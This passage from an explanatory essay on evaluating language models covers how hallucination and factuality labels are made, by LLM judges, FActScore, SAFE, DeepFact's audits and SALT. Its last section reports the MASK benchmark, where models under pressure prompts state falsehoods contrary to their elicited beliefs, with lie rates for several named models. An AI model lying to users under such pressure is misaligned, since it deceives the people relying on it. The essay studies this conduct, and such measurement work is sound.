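The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the support prompt, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

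| Criterion | Prompt style | Share of acceptable answers rejected | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | short | 53% | 0.41 |
| Support | structured | 64% | 0.31 |
| Correctness | short | 12% | 0.71 |
| Correctness | structured | 11% | 0.74 |

The short correctness prompt did nearly as well as the structured one, and their labels differed on only 4.3% of the answers. Its main addition was a sentence explaining that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination. Adding structure to the support prompt reduced agreement, probably because the judge then applied the unsuitable criterion more strictly.

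This experiment also shows how much a judge's labels can change between runs even when everything else stays the same. When the researchers reran the original correctness prompt on Llama's answers, kappa was 0.81 instead of 0.76. That difference is larger than any they found between the correctness prompt and its extended version when both used GPT-5-mini, so small differences between prompts deserve little weight.

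### Two strong judges, one prompt

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the most capable judges in the study, and they responded very differently to the support prompt. The table shows total errors across all three answering models. The annotator had marked 499 of the 900 answers as not hallucinated and the other 401 as hallucinated.

| Label source | Acceptable answers rejected (of 499) | Hallucinated answers accepted (of 401) |
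|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| GPT-5-mini, support prompt | 255 (51%) | 15 (4%) |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 58 (12%) | 66 (16%) |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 26 (5%) | 260 (65%) |
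| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 146 (29%) | 123 (31%) |
| Strict entailment | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 made the lopsided errors described earlier, rejecting 76% of the acceptable answers, while Opus rejected only 17%. The prompt said to reject unsupported claims and ignore outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4's labels are roughly what someone following those instructions literally would produce, so its higher rejection rate doesn't show that it is the worse judge. Opus seems to have applied something closer to the correctness criterion, even though the prompt asked for the support criterion. Valjakka and colleagues didn't identify the cause, and since nobody labelled the answers by the support criterion, we can't say how many of GPT-5.4's 381 rejections were right by that criterion.

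Changing judges is risky even when the prompt stays the same. A team that checked Opus against human labels would have found that the support prompt worked fairly well, but if the team had then switched to GPT-5.4, it would have rejected three-quarters of the acceptable answers. The switch would have made much less difference with the correctness prompt.

Llama-3-8B failed in the opposite direction. With the correctness prompt, it accepted 65% of the hallucinated answers. Leniency towards its own writing can't be the main reason, because it accepted a larger share of Mistral's hallucinated answers (76%) than of its own (63%). To check whether every judge could follow the prompt, the researchers wrote six simple test cases, including a right answer with a true added detail, and all seven judges passed all six. Such cases can show that a judge understands a rule, but not that it can spot a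 false date in a long paragraph.

### Removing the added details

If added details cause the false positives, deleting them should make the judge accept more answers. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both human annotators had marked as not hallucinated. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cut each answer to its core by only deleting words. Human auditors, who saw neither the reference nor the judge's label, checked whether each shortened answer gave the same final answer as the original. They rejected two, leaving 138 pairs.

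The deletions reduced the average answer length from 48.4 words to 15.6. GPT-5-mini, using the support prompt, marked 73 of the 138 original answers as hallucinated (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers, including the Yarra answer, changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed from accepted to rejected.

This is good evidence that added details caused many, though not all, of the false positives. Some of the 32 shortened answers that the judge still rejected may have kept added details, because the auditors checked only whether the final answer was still there. The test also can't fully separate the effect of added details from the effect of length, since deleting details shortens the answer.

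### Overlap rules and entailment models

ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure described earlier, can mark a correct reply wrong when the reference answer is much shorter than the reply. A correct 50-word reply that contains the one-word reference answer once scores about 0.04, far below the usual thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5.

The Helsinki team instead chose the threshold that agreed best with the human labels on two-thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, repeating this until every answer had a label. The thresholds were about 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral. Because they were so low, ROUGE-L rejected only 13% of the acceptable answers but accepted 49% of the hallucinated ones. A wrong answer can share many words with the reference. For example, a reply that replaced "Management" with "Review" in the reference "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS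 International" would match eight of its nine words and score 0.89.

ROUGE-L is therefore lenient in this study because of its threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.3 or 0.5 could only increase rejections, so a published evaluation using those values may well err mainly by rejecting correct answers. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words rather than the words themselves, also had a tuned threshold and made both kinds of error at about the same rate.

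An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports another. The researchers gave it the reference as the supporting text and marked an answer as hallucinated if the probability was below 0.5. This rule rejected 94% of the acceptable answers. It required such literal support that even a reply with no added detail could fail, because the words "Jimmy Carter" alone don't entail that Carter supports Habitat for Humanity. With the threshold lowered to 0.01, the best value when chosen using the human labels, the rule still rejected 37% of the acceptable answers and accepted 30% of the hallucinated ones. Tuning the threshold couldn't fix this, because the model couldn't distinguish true unsupported claims from false ones.

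### Longer answers get worse labels

Even the best judges with the correctness prompt did much worse on long answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A length limit on the answering models cut off 258 of the 900 answers, 192 of them on TruthfulQA. The three judges disagreed with the annotator on 20–23% of the cut-off answers.

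The two human annotators also agreed less on cut-off answers, but the decline was smaller than for the three judges. The annotators' kappa was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on cut-off ones, while the judges' kappa with the first annotator fell from about 0.80 to between 0.53 and 0.58. On complete answers, these judges agreed with the first annotator nearly as well as the second annotator did.

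Calibration studies that use these judges are therefore still open to the length effect described earlier.

### How good the human labels are

These errors are all counted by taking the first annotator's labels as correct. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, and Valjakka and colleagues didn't settle those disagreements or use the second annotator's labels in the main results. If each annotator was wrong in about half of those cases, around 5% of the gold labels would be wrong, plus any that both annotators got wrong. So some of the judges' apparent errors are probably the first annotator's mistakes, but too few to explain the large differences between prompts.

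The annotators could consult Wikipedia and other web sources, but nobody logged when they did, so we can't tell which labels they verified and which they inferred from memory. They could also use AI fact-checking tools, though not as the only basis for a label. If they did so often, the gold labels may be slightly biased towards the judges' own mistakes.

Valjakka and colleagues wrote the correctness prompt to follow the annotation rules, so a judge using it should agree better with labels made under those rules. The improvement shows that a judge can apply the criterion it is given, and that the criterion strongly affects the labels. It doesn't show that correctness is the right criterion for every benchmark, and they don't claim it does. They studied only English questions, short references and three small answering models. More capable models might add fewer false details, or more true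 ones.

### Agreement figures from two other studies

Even when labellers agree on most answers, the criterion for a right answer can be unclear. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label answers from six models in English and Arabic, in order to train and test classifiers that detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity. An annotator fluent in both languages labelled 180 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them.

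The annotator's instructions defined a hallucination as anything "factually incorrect, fabricated, or unsupported" relative to the question or reference, and a faithful answer as one that was accurate and relevant. The Yarra reply fits both definitions. GPT-4o was asked whether the answer was factually correct relative to the reference. Replies that fit both definitions may have been rare, since the answering models were told to be concise, but the 91.1% agreement doesn't show which criterion the labels follow in those cases. That figure also comes from a sample in which GPT-4o had marked half the answers correct and half incorrect, so agreement over a whole dataset could be higher or lower.

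Mathematics seems like an easier case, because a problem usually has one final answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would solve a problem from its internal activity before it had written anything. GPT-4o mini labelled the training answers from one model, and paid master's students in technical subjects labelled the test answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with the students on 94.8% of answers to Chinese school problems, 93.4% of answers to olympiad problems, and 90.9% of answers to AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Agreement was lowest on AQuA even though it is the only one of the three with multiple-choice options, which might be expected to make its answers the easiest to match.

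GPT-4o mini labelled both the training and test answers for a second model. On AQuA, the new method predicted these test labels with 64.7% accuracy, against 60.1% for a baseline that read only the text. This 4.6-point difference is about half the rate at which GPT-4o mini disagreed with humans on the first model's AQuA answers. Label errors affect both methods, so the difference could still be real, but Afzal and colleagues were right to advise caution about these results. With the first model, they used cheap labels for training and human labels for the final test, which is a sensible way to divide a limited budget.

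### What a labelling guide should say

Most of these problems come from decisions that nobody wrote down. A labelling guide should record those decisions before labelling starts, and the LLM judge should receive the same rules as the human annotators.

The guide should begin with the criterion and an example of a right answer with a true added detail, because the two criteria treat such answers differently. It must also specify whether the label covers the whole reply or only its core answer. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" is wrong as a whole even though its core answer is right. In mathematics, the same choice determines how to label a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning.

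For the correctness criterion, annotators need to know when to look something up, which sources they may use and how long to search. They should record the source each time, which would have solved the logging problem in the Helsinki study. The guide should offer a "cannot determine" label for details they can't confirm or refute, because otherwise some annotators will accept these details and others will reject them. It should also let annotators flag a reference that seems wrong. Without that option, they have no good label for a reply that is right when the reference is false.

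Abstentions, such as "I am not sure", should have a separate label. The Helsinki guide marks them as not hallucinated and TruthfulQA counts them as truthful, although the model has not answered the question. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. If the labels distinguish right, wrong and abstained, anyone can compute either score later. Labelling instructions should also cover replies that hedge and then answer. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Lyon" contains a claim, and if Lyon is wrong, a calibration study should count the reply as a wrong answer given with low confidence.

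Partial answers need a similar decision. In OpenAI's check of SimpleQA, for example, some answers left out the month of a date. Under the Helsinki guide, an incomplete answer counts as hallucinated only if it also says something false, and Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label can't express partial correctness. One solution is to use two labels, one for whether the reply contains a false claim and one for whether it gives every part the question asks for. The builders should list those parts next to the reference answer, so annotators don't each decide for themselves whether "March 1968" needed a day.

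Under the Helsinki correctness prompt, an answer that is wrong but vague does not count as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. This makes sense for counting fabricated facts, but it would inflate accuracy if the evaluator treated every answer without a hallucination as right. The guide should state how precise an answer has to be, including the acceptable range for numbers. It should also state whether annotators should exclude replies cut off by a length limit or label them as they stand. Annotators should mark these replies in either case.

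Human annotators shouldn't see the judge model's verdict before they choose their own label. An annotator who sees "hallucinated" next to a long reply may look only for something to justify it, and the resulting agreement would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Alansari and colleagues hid GPT-4o's labels for this reason. Annotators also shouldn't see the name of the model that wrote the reply or its stated confidence. If they give confident replies the benefit of the doubt, their errors will depend on confidence, the quantity a calibration study tests. Annotators can discuss difficult cases after recording their first labels, and the dataset's builders should keep both the first and final labels.

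## Labelling long answers claim by claim

A biography or research report makes dozens of claims, and a single label for the whole text doesn't show which ones are wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's short biographies contained an average of 35 separate facts. If a model got each fact right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of 35-fact biographies would be free of errors. A biography with one wrong date would also get the same label as one that was entirely made up. Labelling each sentence only partly solves this, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

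### From a paragraph to a score

The usual alternative is to split the text into claims that each state one thing, then look for evidence on each. The evaluator labels each claim supported, contradicted or undecidable and combines the labels into a score. For example, suppose a model writes this about an invented engineer: "Ada Lindqvist, born in Bergen in 1931, trained as an engineer, designed the Storvik bridge and won a national prize in 1974."

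| Claim | What the evidence contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bergen | An obituary confirms it | supported |
| She was born in 1931 | The obituary confirms it | supported |
| She trained as an engineer | A university register confirms it | supported |
| She designed the Storvik bridge | The bridge's records name someone else | contradicted |
| She won a national prize in 1974 | Nothing either way | undecidable |

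The score depends on what the evaluator does with the prize.

| Rule for the undecidable claim | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Count it as half wrong | 3.5 of 5 | 70% |
| Leave it out | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Count it as right unless something contradicts it | 4 of 5 | 80% |

If the model had stated 70% confidence in every claim, it would look overconfident by 10 points under the first rule, which is the support criterion from the previous section, and underconfident by 10 points under the last, which is close to the correctness criterion. *FactBench* (2024) falls between these rules. It gives an undecidable claim a fixed fraction of the penalty for an unsupported one, because the claim may be true but impossible to confirm with a web search.

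How the evaluator splits the answer into claims also affects the score. If the evaluator keeps "born in Bergen in 1931" as one claim, there are four claims instead of five, and the score under the first rule falls from 60% to 50%.

A labeller also needs a rule for claims that the evidence covers only in part. Under the judge instructions in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a claim is refuted if the evidence contradicts any part of it, and unverifiable if the evidence does not address it. The *CompareDR* (2026) instructions add a "partial" label for claims that the evidence supports only in part. They also specify that failing to obtain a source is not a factual error; otherwise, a paywall could lower a model's score.

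### FActScore and the Wikipedia standard

FActScore, which set the pattern for later work, defines the score of a response y, split into a list of facts A, against a knowledge source C:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × (number of facts in A that C supports)

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in C don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same three. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well.

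FActScore used biographies that three models wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, first split the biographies into facts, and human annotators revised the results. Other annotators, who were freelancers paid $15–25 an hour, then used English Wikipedia to mark each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two freelancers labelled the same 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for those by PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Both relied on Wikipedia, so they could agree on a wrong label where Wikipedia was wrong.

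The work cost about $4 per biography. At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work to check 26 to 41 facts, or well under a minute per fact. Verifying a single claim from scratch for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* cost nearly twice as much as checking a whole biography.

The resulting scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. They depend heavily on how facts labelled "irrelevant" are counted. The annotation rules called for removing these facts without checking them, but the published scores match the label counts only if they stay in the denominator. Leaving them out would give roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Whether that makes it less factual or just less focused is debatable, and readers can't see this issue from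 the 71.5% score alone.

The "not supported" label also covers more than false claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were mostly facts that they would have expected Wikipedia to mention if true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Five were subjective statements, one was irrelevant and one came from a mistake in Wikipedia. The last three were annotation errors, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page. For example, the newspaper *Românul*'s page confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked there. Thirty facts are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

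This matters for one of the study's main findings, that scores fall sharply for less well-known people (from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT). The labels can't separate two effects that would both lower these scores. Models surely know less about obscure people, and obscure people probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, so more of the true claims about them would be labelled unsupported.

Min and colleagues also automated the checking and reported an error rate below 2%. This is the gap between the estimated score and the human one, so it is a poor guide to how often individual labels are wrong. As a checker, ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a method built on LLaMA, Meta's open model. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which inflated the score. The LLaMA method made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. Its score was within 1.4 points of the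 human one for InstructGPT's answers and 0.4 for ChatGPT's, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI's. An evaluator with a new model and no human labels can't know in advance which method will come close to the human score, and Min and colleagues sensibly recommend running both.

FActScore doesn't measure what a biography leaves out. A model can raise its score by stating only a few safe facts or by declining to write about obscure people, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

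### SAFE and the hundred disagreements

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a test set covering open domains, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers. SAFE splits an answer into facts and uses Google Search results as evidence instead of a fixed source. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did the labelling and that the final score, F1@K, also accounts for the answer length people prefer.

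SAFE's labels matched human annotators' labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was judged right in 76. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, and both sides were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. The researchers described SAFE's performance as "superhuman".

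The 93% assumes that SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, and that the 100 disagreements were settled correctly. The sample can't establish either. It contains only disagreements, so it can't reveal facts that both mislabelled. Somebody also had to decide who was right in the 100 cases, using some kind of evidence, so those decisions are inferred labels too. Suppose the annotators had to go by Wikipedia, as Min and colleagues' freelancers did, while whoever settled the disagreements accepted anything a web search confirmed. A true fact missing from Wikipedia would then count as an annotator's mistake, even though the annotator had followed the instructions. The result would still favour SAFE as a guide to what is true, but it would be weaker evidence that SAFE judges better than the annotators when both use the same sources.

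Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. That is a fair objection to the word, but it matters less to the practical case for SAFE, because most evaluators would otherwise hire crowd workers.

SAFE can also make mistakes because it reads only the short extracts on a search results page, not the pages themselves. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which proposes a rival checker and reports that it agrees better with human annotators, gives examples of SAFE rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because no extract stated it plainly, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. It accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award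 nominations because repetitive search extracts misled it. *CompareDR*'s instructions do not allow search extracts as proof.

### Experts who label once

AI systems now write long research reports that cite dozens of papers. A single claim may draw on several of them, and even a specialist may need hours to check it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could label these claims reliably. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field, generated reports on the students' own research questions, and let each student choose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

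The researchers hid 143 claims whose answers they already knew among the others. They made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports. For example, they changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) to one per 300, and in another sentence they swapped two studies' authors. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%).

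The experts' 39% error rate on the hidden claims can't be applied directly to ordinary claims, because far more of the hidden claims were false. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so the experts must have accepted many of the planted errors. If they got all 23 true claims right, they missed 56 of the 120 false ones. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported, so at the same error rates the experts would have labelled about 87% of the ordinary claims correctly. Their real accuracy could be well below that, since they probably rejected some true claims too. It is more certain that they overlooked a large share of subtle errors in their own fields, even though their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

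### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues propose keeping labels open to challenge, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. Each claim is stored with a label and a written reason for that label. An AI fact-checker, the challenger, then labels every claim. Where its label differs from the stored one, it must submit its own label with evidence and a reason. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares the two reasons and changes the stored label if the challenger's reason is stronger. The evaluator scores the challenger only after these changes.

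The same experts audited three challengers in turn. They were told that both the challenger's labels and their own contained mistakes, but not how good each challenger was.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
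| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the experts usually changed their labels when the challenger was right and kept them when it was wrong. On 40 of the hidden claims, the expert was wrong and the challenger right, and the experts changed 32 of those labels. On another 23, the expert was right and the challenger wrong, and the experts kept 19. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and none of those labels improved. Because the procedure relies on disagreement, it can't correct a mistake that the expert and challenger share, at least until it uses a challenger that doesn't make the same mistake.

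It is harder to say how much of the 30-point gain came from auditing itself. The experts saw the same claims up to four times and spent about 50% more time on them, so some might have caught their own mistakes without a challenger. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels unaided for the same number of hours. Such a group would have settled this. Still, the quick improvement in the first audit and the pattern of accepted challenges suggest that the challengers' evidence helped a great deal.

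Auditing every disagreement may not be necessary. When Huang and colleagues replayed the process with a random three-quarters of the disagreements audited in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%. With only a quarter audited, it reached 76.2%.

The researchers released a dataset, DeepFact-Bench, and a fact-checking program, DeepFact-Eval, though Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* refers to both as datasets. DeepFact-Bench contains 944 claims from 20 reports, and each claim comes with its report, label and reason. The 621 claims in the table are the test set, and the other 323, from computer science reports, are for development. DeepFact-Eval served as a challenger in the last two audits.

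That double role makes DeepFact-Eval's scores harder to compare with those of other systems. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with 83.4% of the final test labels, against 69.1% for GPT-Researcher, the best earlier system. But the experts had changed labels in response to DeepFact-Eval's arguments, while GPT-Researcher was never used to challenge any. Some of the 14-point lead may therefore come from those changes. Huang and colleagues report that no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose answers didn't depend on the audits. So it is probably the best of the systems tested, though the size of its lead is much less certain.

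A similar problem affects their check on SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels there, and in 12 of these cases the stored evidence didn't justify the stored label. For example, SciFact labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, based on a study that found no convincing link for common variants of the gene but didn't rule out a link for the gene as a whole. After adjusting for such cases, Huang and colleagues raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. But the estimate could only go up, because they re-examined only the disagreements and still counted DeepFact-Eval as correct wherever it agreed with a wrong label.

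### Can scores from different dates be compared?

If the labels keep changing, scores from March and September may not be comparable. Changing 31 of the 621 test labels, or 5%, could move a system's score by up to five points without any change in the system. A new system could then appear to beat an old one just because its developers tested it later.

Huang and colleagues reply that researchers should state the benchmark version with every score they report. Maintainers would publish a list of changes with each release, and anyone comparing systems over time would either use one frozen version or re-score the old systems' saved outputs against the new labels. The published version of their paper follows this rule by reporting its scores on a frozen release.

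Re-scoring takes little work, because the old system has already labelled the claims and the evaluator only has to compare two lists. Scores on a frozen version are also just as comparable as scores on an ordinary fixed benchmark, and the frozen version is likely to contain fewer mistakes. But re-scoring requires saved outputs. Many published results give only a percentage, and the outputs can't be produced again if the old system is no longer available.

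Systems that helped to shape a benchmark's labels keep their advantage even after a version is frozen. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. This is a particular risk because they plan to use AI auditors for most future updates. They propose that experts recheck the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of them.

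A list of changes would be more useful if it separated corrected mistakes from changes prompted by new evidence. SciFact has a "true" label for the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase in such events, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A system that accepted the claim in 2020 had judged the available evidence correctly, and re-scoring its answer against a 2026 label would hide that.

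### Making the answer known in advance

The planted errors in DeepFact avoid most of these difficulties because the researchers knew what they had changed. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, apply the same idea to entire answers. Their benchmark, SALT, generates tasks whose complete answers a program can compute. In some tasks, the model multiplies two large matrices, predicts the output of a Python function, or writes the complement of a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. In others, it lists every truth value that follows from a set of logical formulas, or every animal mentioned in a passage, in order. The main results cover six tasks and more than 50,000 separately labelled units.

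The model puts its final answer between fixed markers, and a program splits the answer into units, such as the entries of a matrix. Each unit is right only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position of the correct answer. If an entry should be 135, 13 and −135 are both wrong. No person or LLM judge has to split the text, look for evidence or interpret a claim. Evaluators can also generate new tasks whenever old ones might have leaked into training data.

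Amit and colleagues call these labels "zero-noise", which is true if one accepts their definition of a right unit. Suppose the correct list of animals is cat, dog, fox, owl, and the model leaves out the cat. The other three animals are all marked wrong because each appears one place too early. Amit and colleagues also tried a more flexible way of lining up the answers, which affected some tasks. They kept the strict version because they considered it more realistic, which is reasonable for a matrix but less obviously so for a list of animals.

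Within a single long answer, confidence often barely distinguished right units from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. It worked significantly better on whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix. Because the labels are exact, label errors can't explain the weak result on small units, as they might if an LLM judge had supplied the labels. A later section derives how label errors distort AUROC.

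Because the correct answers in the DNA task were known, Amit and colleagues could also test how errors spread. They altered letters that a model had already written, then had it write the next one. This made the next letter more likely to be wrong, even though the correct letter depended only on the original sequence. The same experiment would be hard to run on a biography, because changing a birth year also changes which later statements about the person's age are consistent with it.

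SALT leaves out most of what makes factual writing difficult to label, including disputed claims, missing evidence, vague wording and facts that change over time. A model that loses its place while copying a long DNA sequence may fail for quite different reasons from one that invents a prize for an obscure engineer.

The evidence on whether SALT's results carry over is mixed. Its ranking of models by accuracy is close to the rankings from two exams, MMLU-Pro (a correlation of 0.84) and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (0.85). The benchmark is meant to rank confidence measures, and that ranking agreed moderately well with results on AIME, a mathematics competition (0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE, using whole lines), but only weakly with results on MMLU-Pro. All three comparison sets have short answers, so they don't test whether a confidence measure that does well on matrices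 would identify the false claims in a biography.

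## Labelling honesty from a model's inferred beliefs

A program can supply exact labels for SALT's matrices, but an honesty label depends on what the model believes, which evaluators can only infer. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues, who built MASK, avoid this dispute by using elicited beliefs, which are the model's consistent answers to neutral questions. They also expect its answers to related questions to agree with those beliefs. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a similarly practical approach, attributing a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

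### How MASK labels a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each centres on a proposition with a value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

1. The evaluators give the model a pressure prompt, a scenario written by a person in which telling the truth conflicts with some other goal. The model might have to write a grant proposal or a press statement, for instance.
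2. Separately, with only "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt, they ask the model neutrally about the same proposition three times.
3. If the proposition has a yes-or-no value, they ask two more questions about related details. A model that doesn't know, or whose answers conflict, counts as having no belief.
4. An LLM judge reads each reply and records which value, if any, it gives the proposition. "All scientific evidence indicates" commits the model to a value, but "some people say" doesn't.
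5. A program compares the value in the pressured reply with the value in the neutral replies. If they differ, the label is "lie". If they match, it is "honest". A model that evaded the question or had no belief gets neither label.

The labels cover only false statements, not misleading omissions. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone, and they treat that as enough without checking the model's intent in each case.

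In one of the six types of scenario, the system prompt states a fact and encourages the model to give the user a false account. The evaluators ask no neutral questions here because they assume the model believes that fact.

### Errors in the truth labels

The comparison in step 5 doesn't use the true answer. The table shows what happens if the benchmark's file wrongly records that the poverty rate was not above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

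| Model's belief | Pressured reply | Label | Belief accurate, with the correct truth label? | Belief accurate, with the wrong truth label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | honest | yes | no |
| above 5% | not above 5% | lie | yes | no |
| not above 5% | not above 5% | honest | no | yes |
| not above 5% | above 5% | lie | no | yes |

The error reverses every accuracy entry but doesn't change the honesty labels. In the last row, the model lies even though its reply happens to be true.

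The two models that supplied most of the truth labels, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also among those tested. Both got credit for any shared mistake that survived the final review. Their accuracy scores (78.6% and 80.1%) may therefore be slightly too high compared with those of other models, but their lie rates don't have this problem.

The scenarios that supply the fact in the prompt are an exception. They use the recorded fact in place of the model's belief, so recording it wrongly could cause an honest reply to be labelled a lie. In general, mistakes about the belief do more damage than mistakes about the truth, because the accuracy and honesty scores both use the belief. If the judge misreads a model's neutral answers, both labels can be wrong.

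### Replies that are neither honest nor lies

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. The table gives results for five of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The fifth column leaves out replies that were labelled neither honest nor a lie.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honest, as a share of honest and lie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
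| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 64% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 33% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 18% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 44% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 51% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of the models Ren and colleagues tested, and therefore the highest honesty score, 86.9%, but it was honest in only 13.9% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest more than three times as often, but its honesty score was 73.4%. A model can't lie about something on which it has no settled belief, so ignorance can raise its honesty score.

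This affects one of the study's main findings, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied in any run. The data still don't show that size makes models more honest, but the evidence that it makes them less honest is weak.

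The ten-run measure is much stricter and raises GPT-4o's lie rate from 44.5% to 63.0%. Some of that increase comes from examples where the model lies in only some runs, but labelling errors also accumulate over the ten runs. If the judge wrongly labelled 3% of honest runs as lies, independently each time, 26% of completely honest examples would get at least one false "lie" label in ten runs.

### Two checks on MASK's labels

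Ren and colleagues drew 150 examples from across all the models and scenario types, and did the judge's work by hand at each step. The final label matched the automated one in 86.4% of cases. With a sample of 150, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 92%. (No whole number of examples is 86.4% of 150, so the calculation may have left a few out.)

This is decent evidence that the judge reads replies much as a person does, but not that the neutral answers express the model's beliefs, because the human labellers worked from the same neutral answers and applied the same rule. If a prompt had changed what the model believed, both sets of labels would be wrong in the same way.

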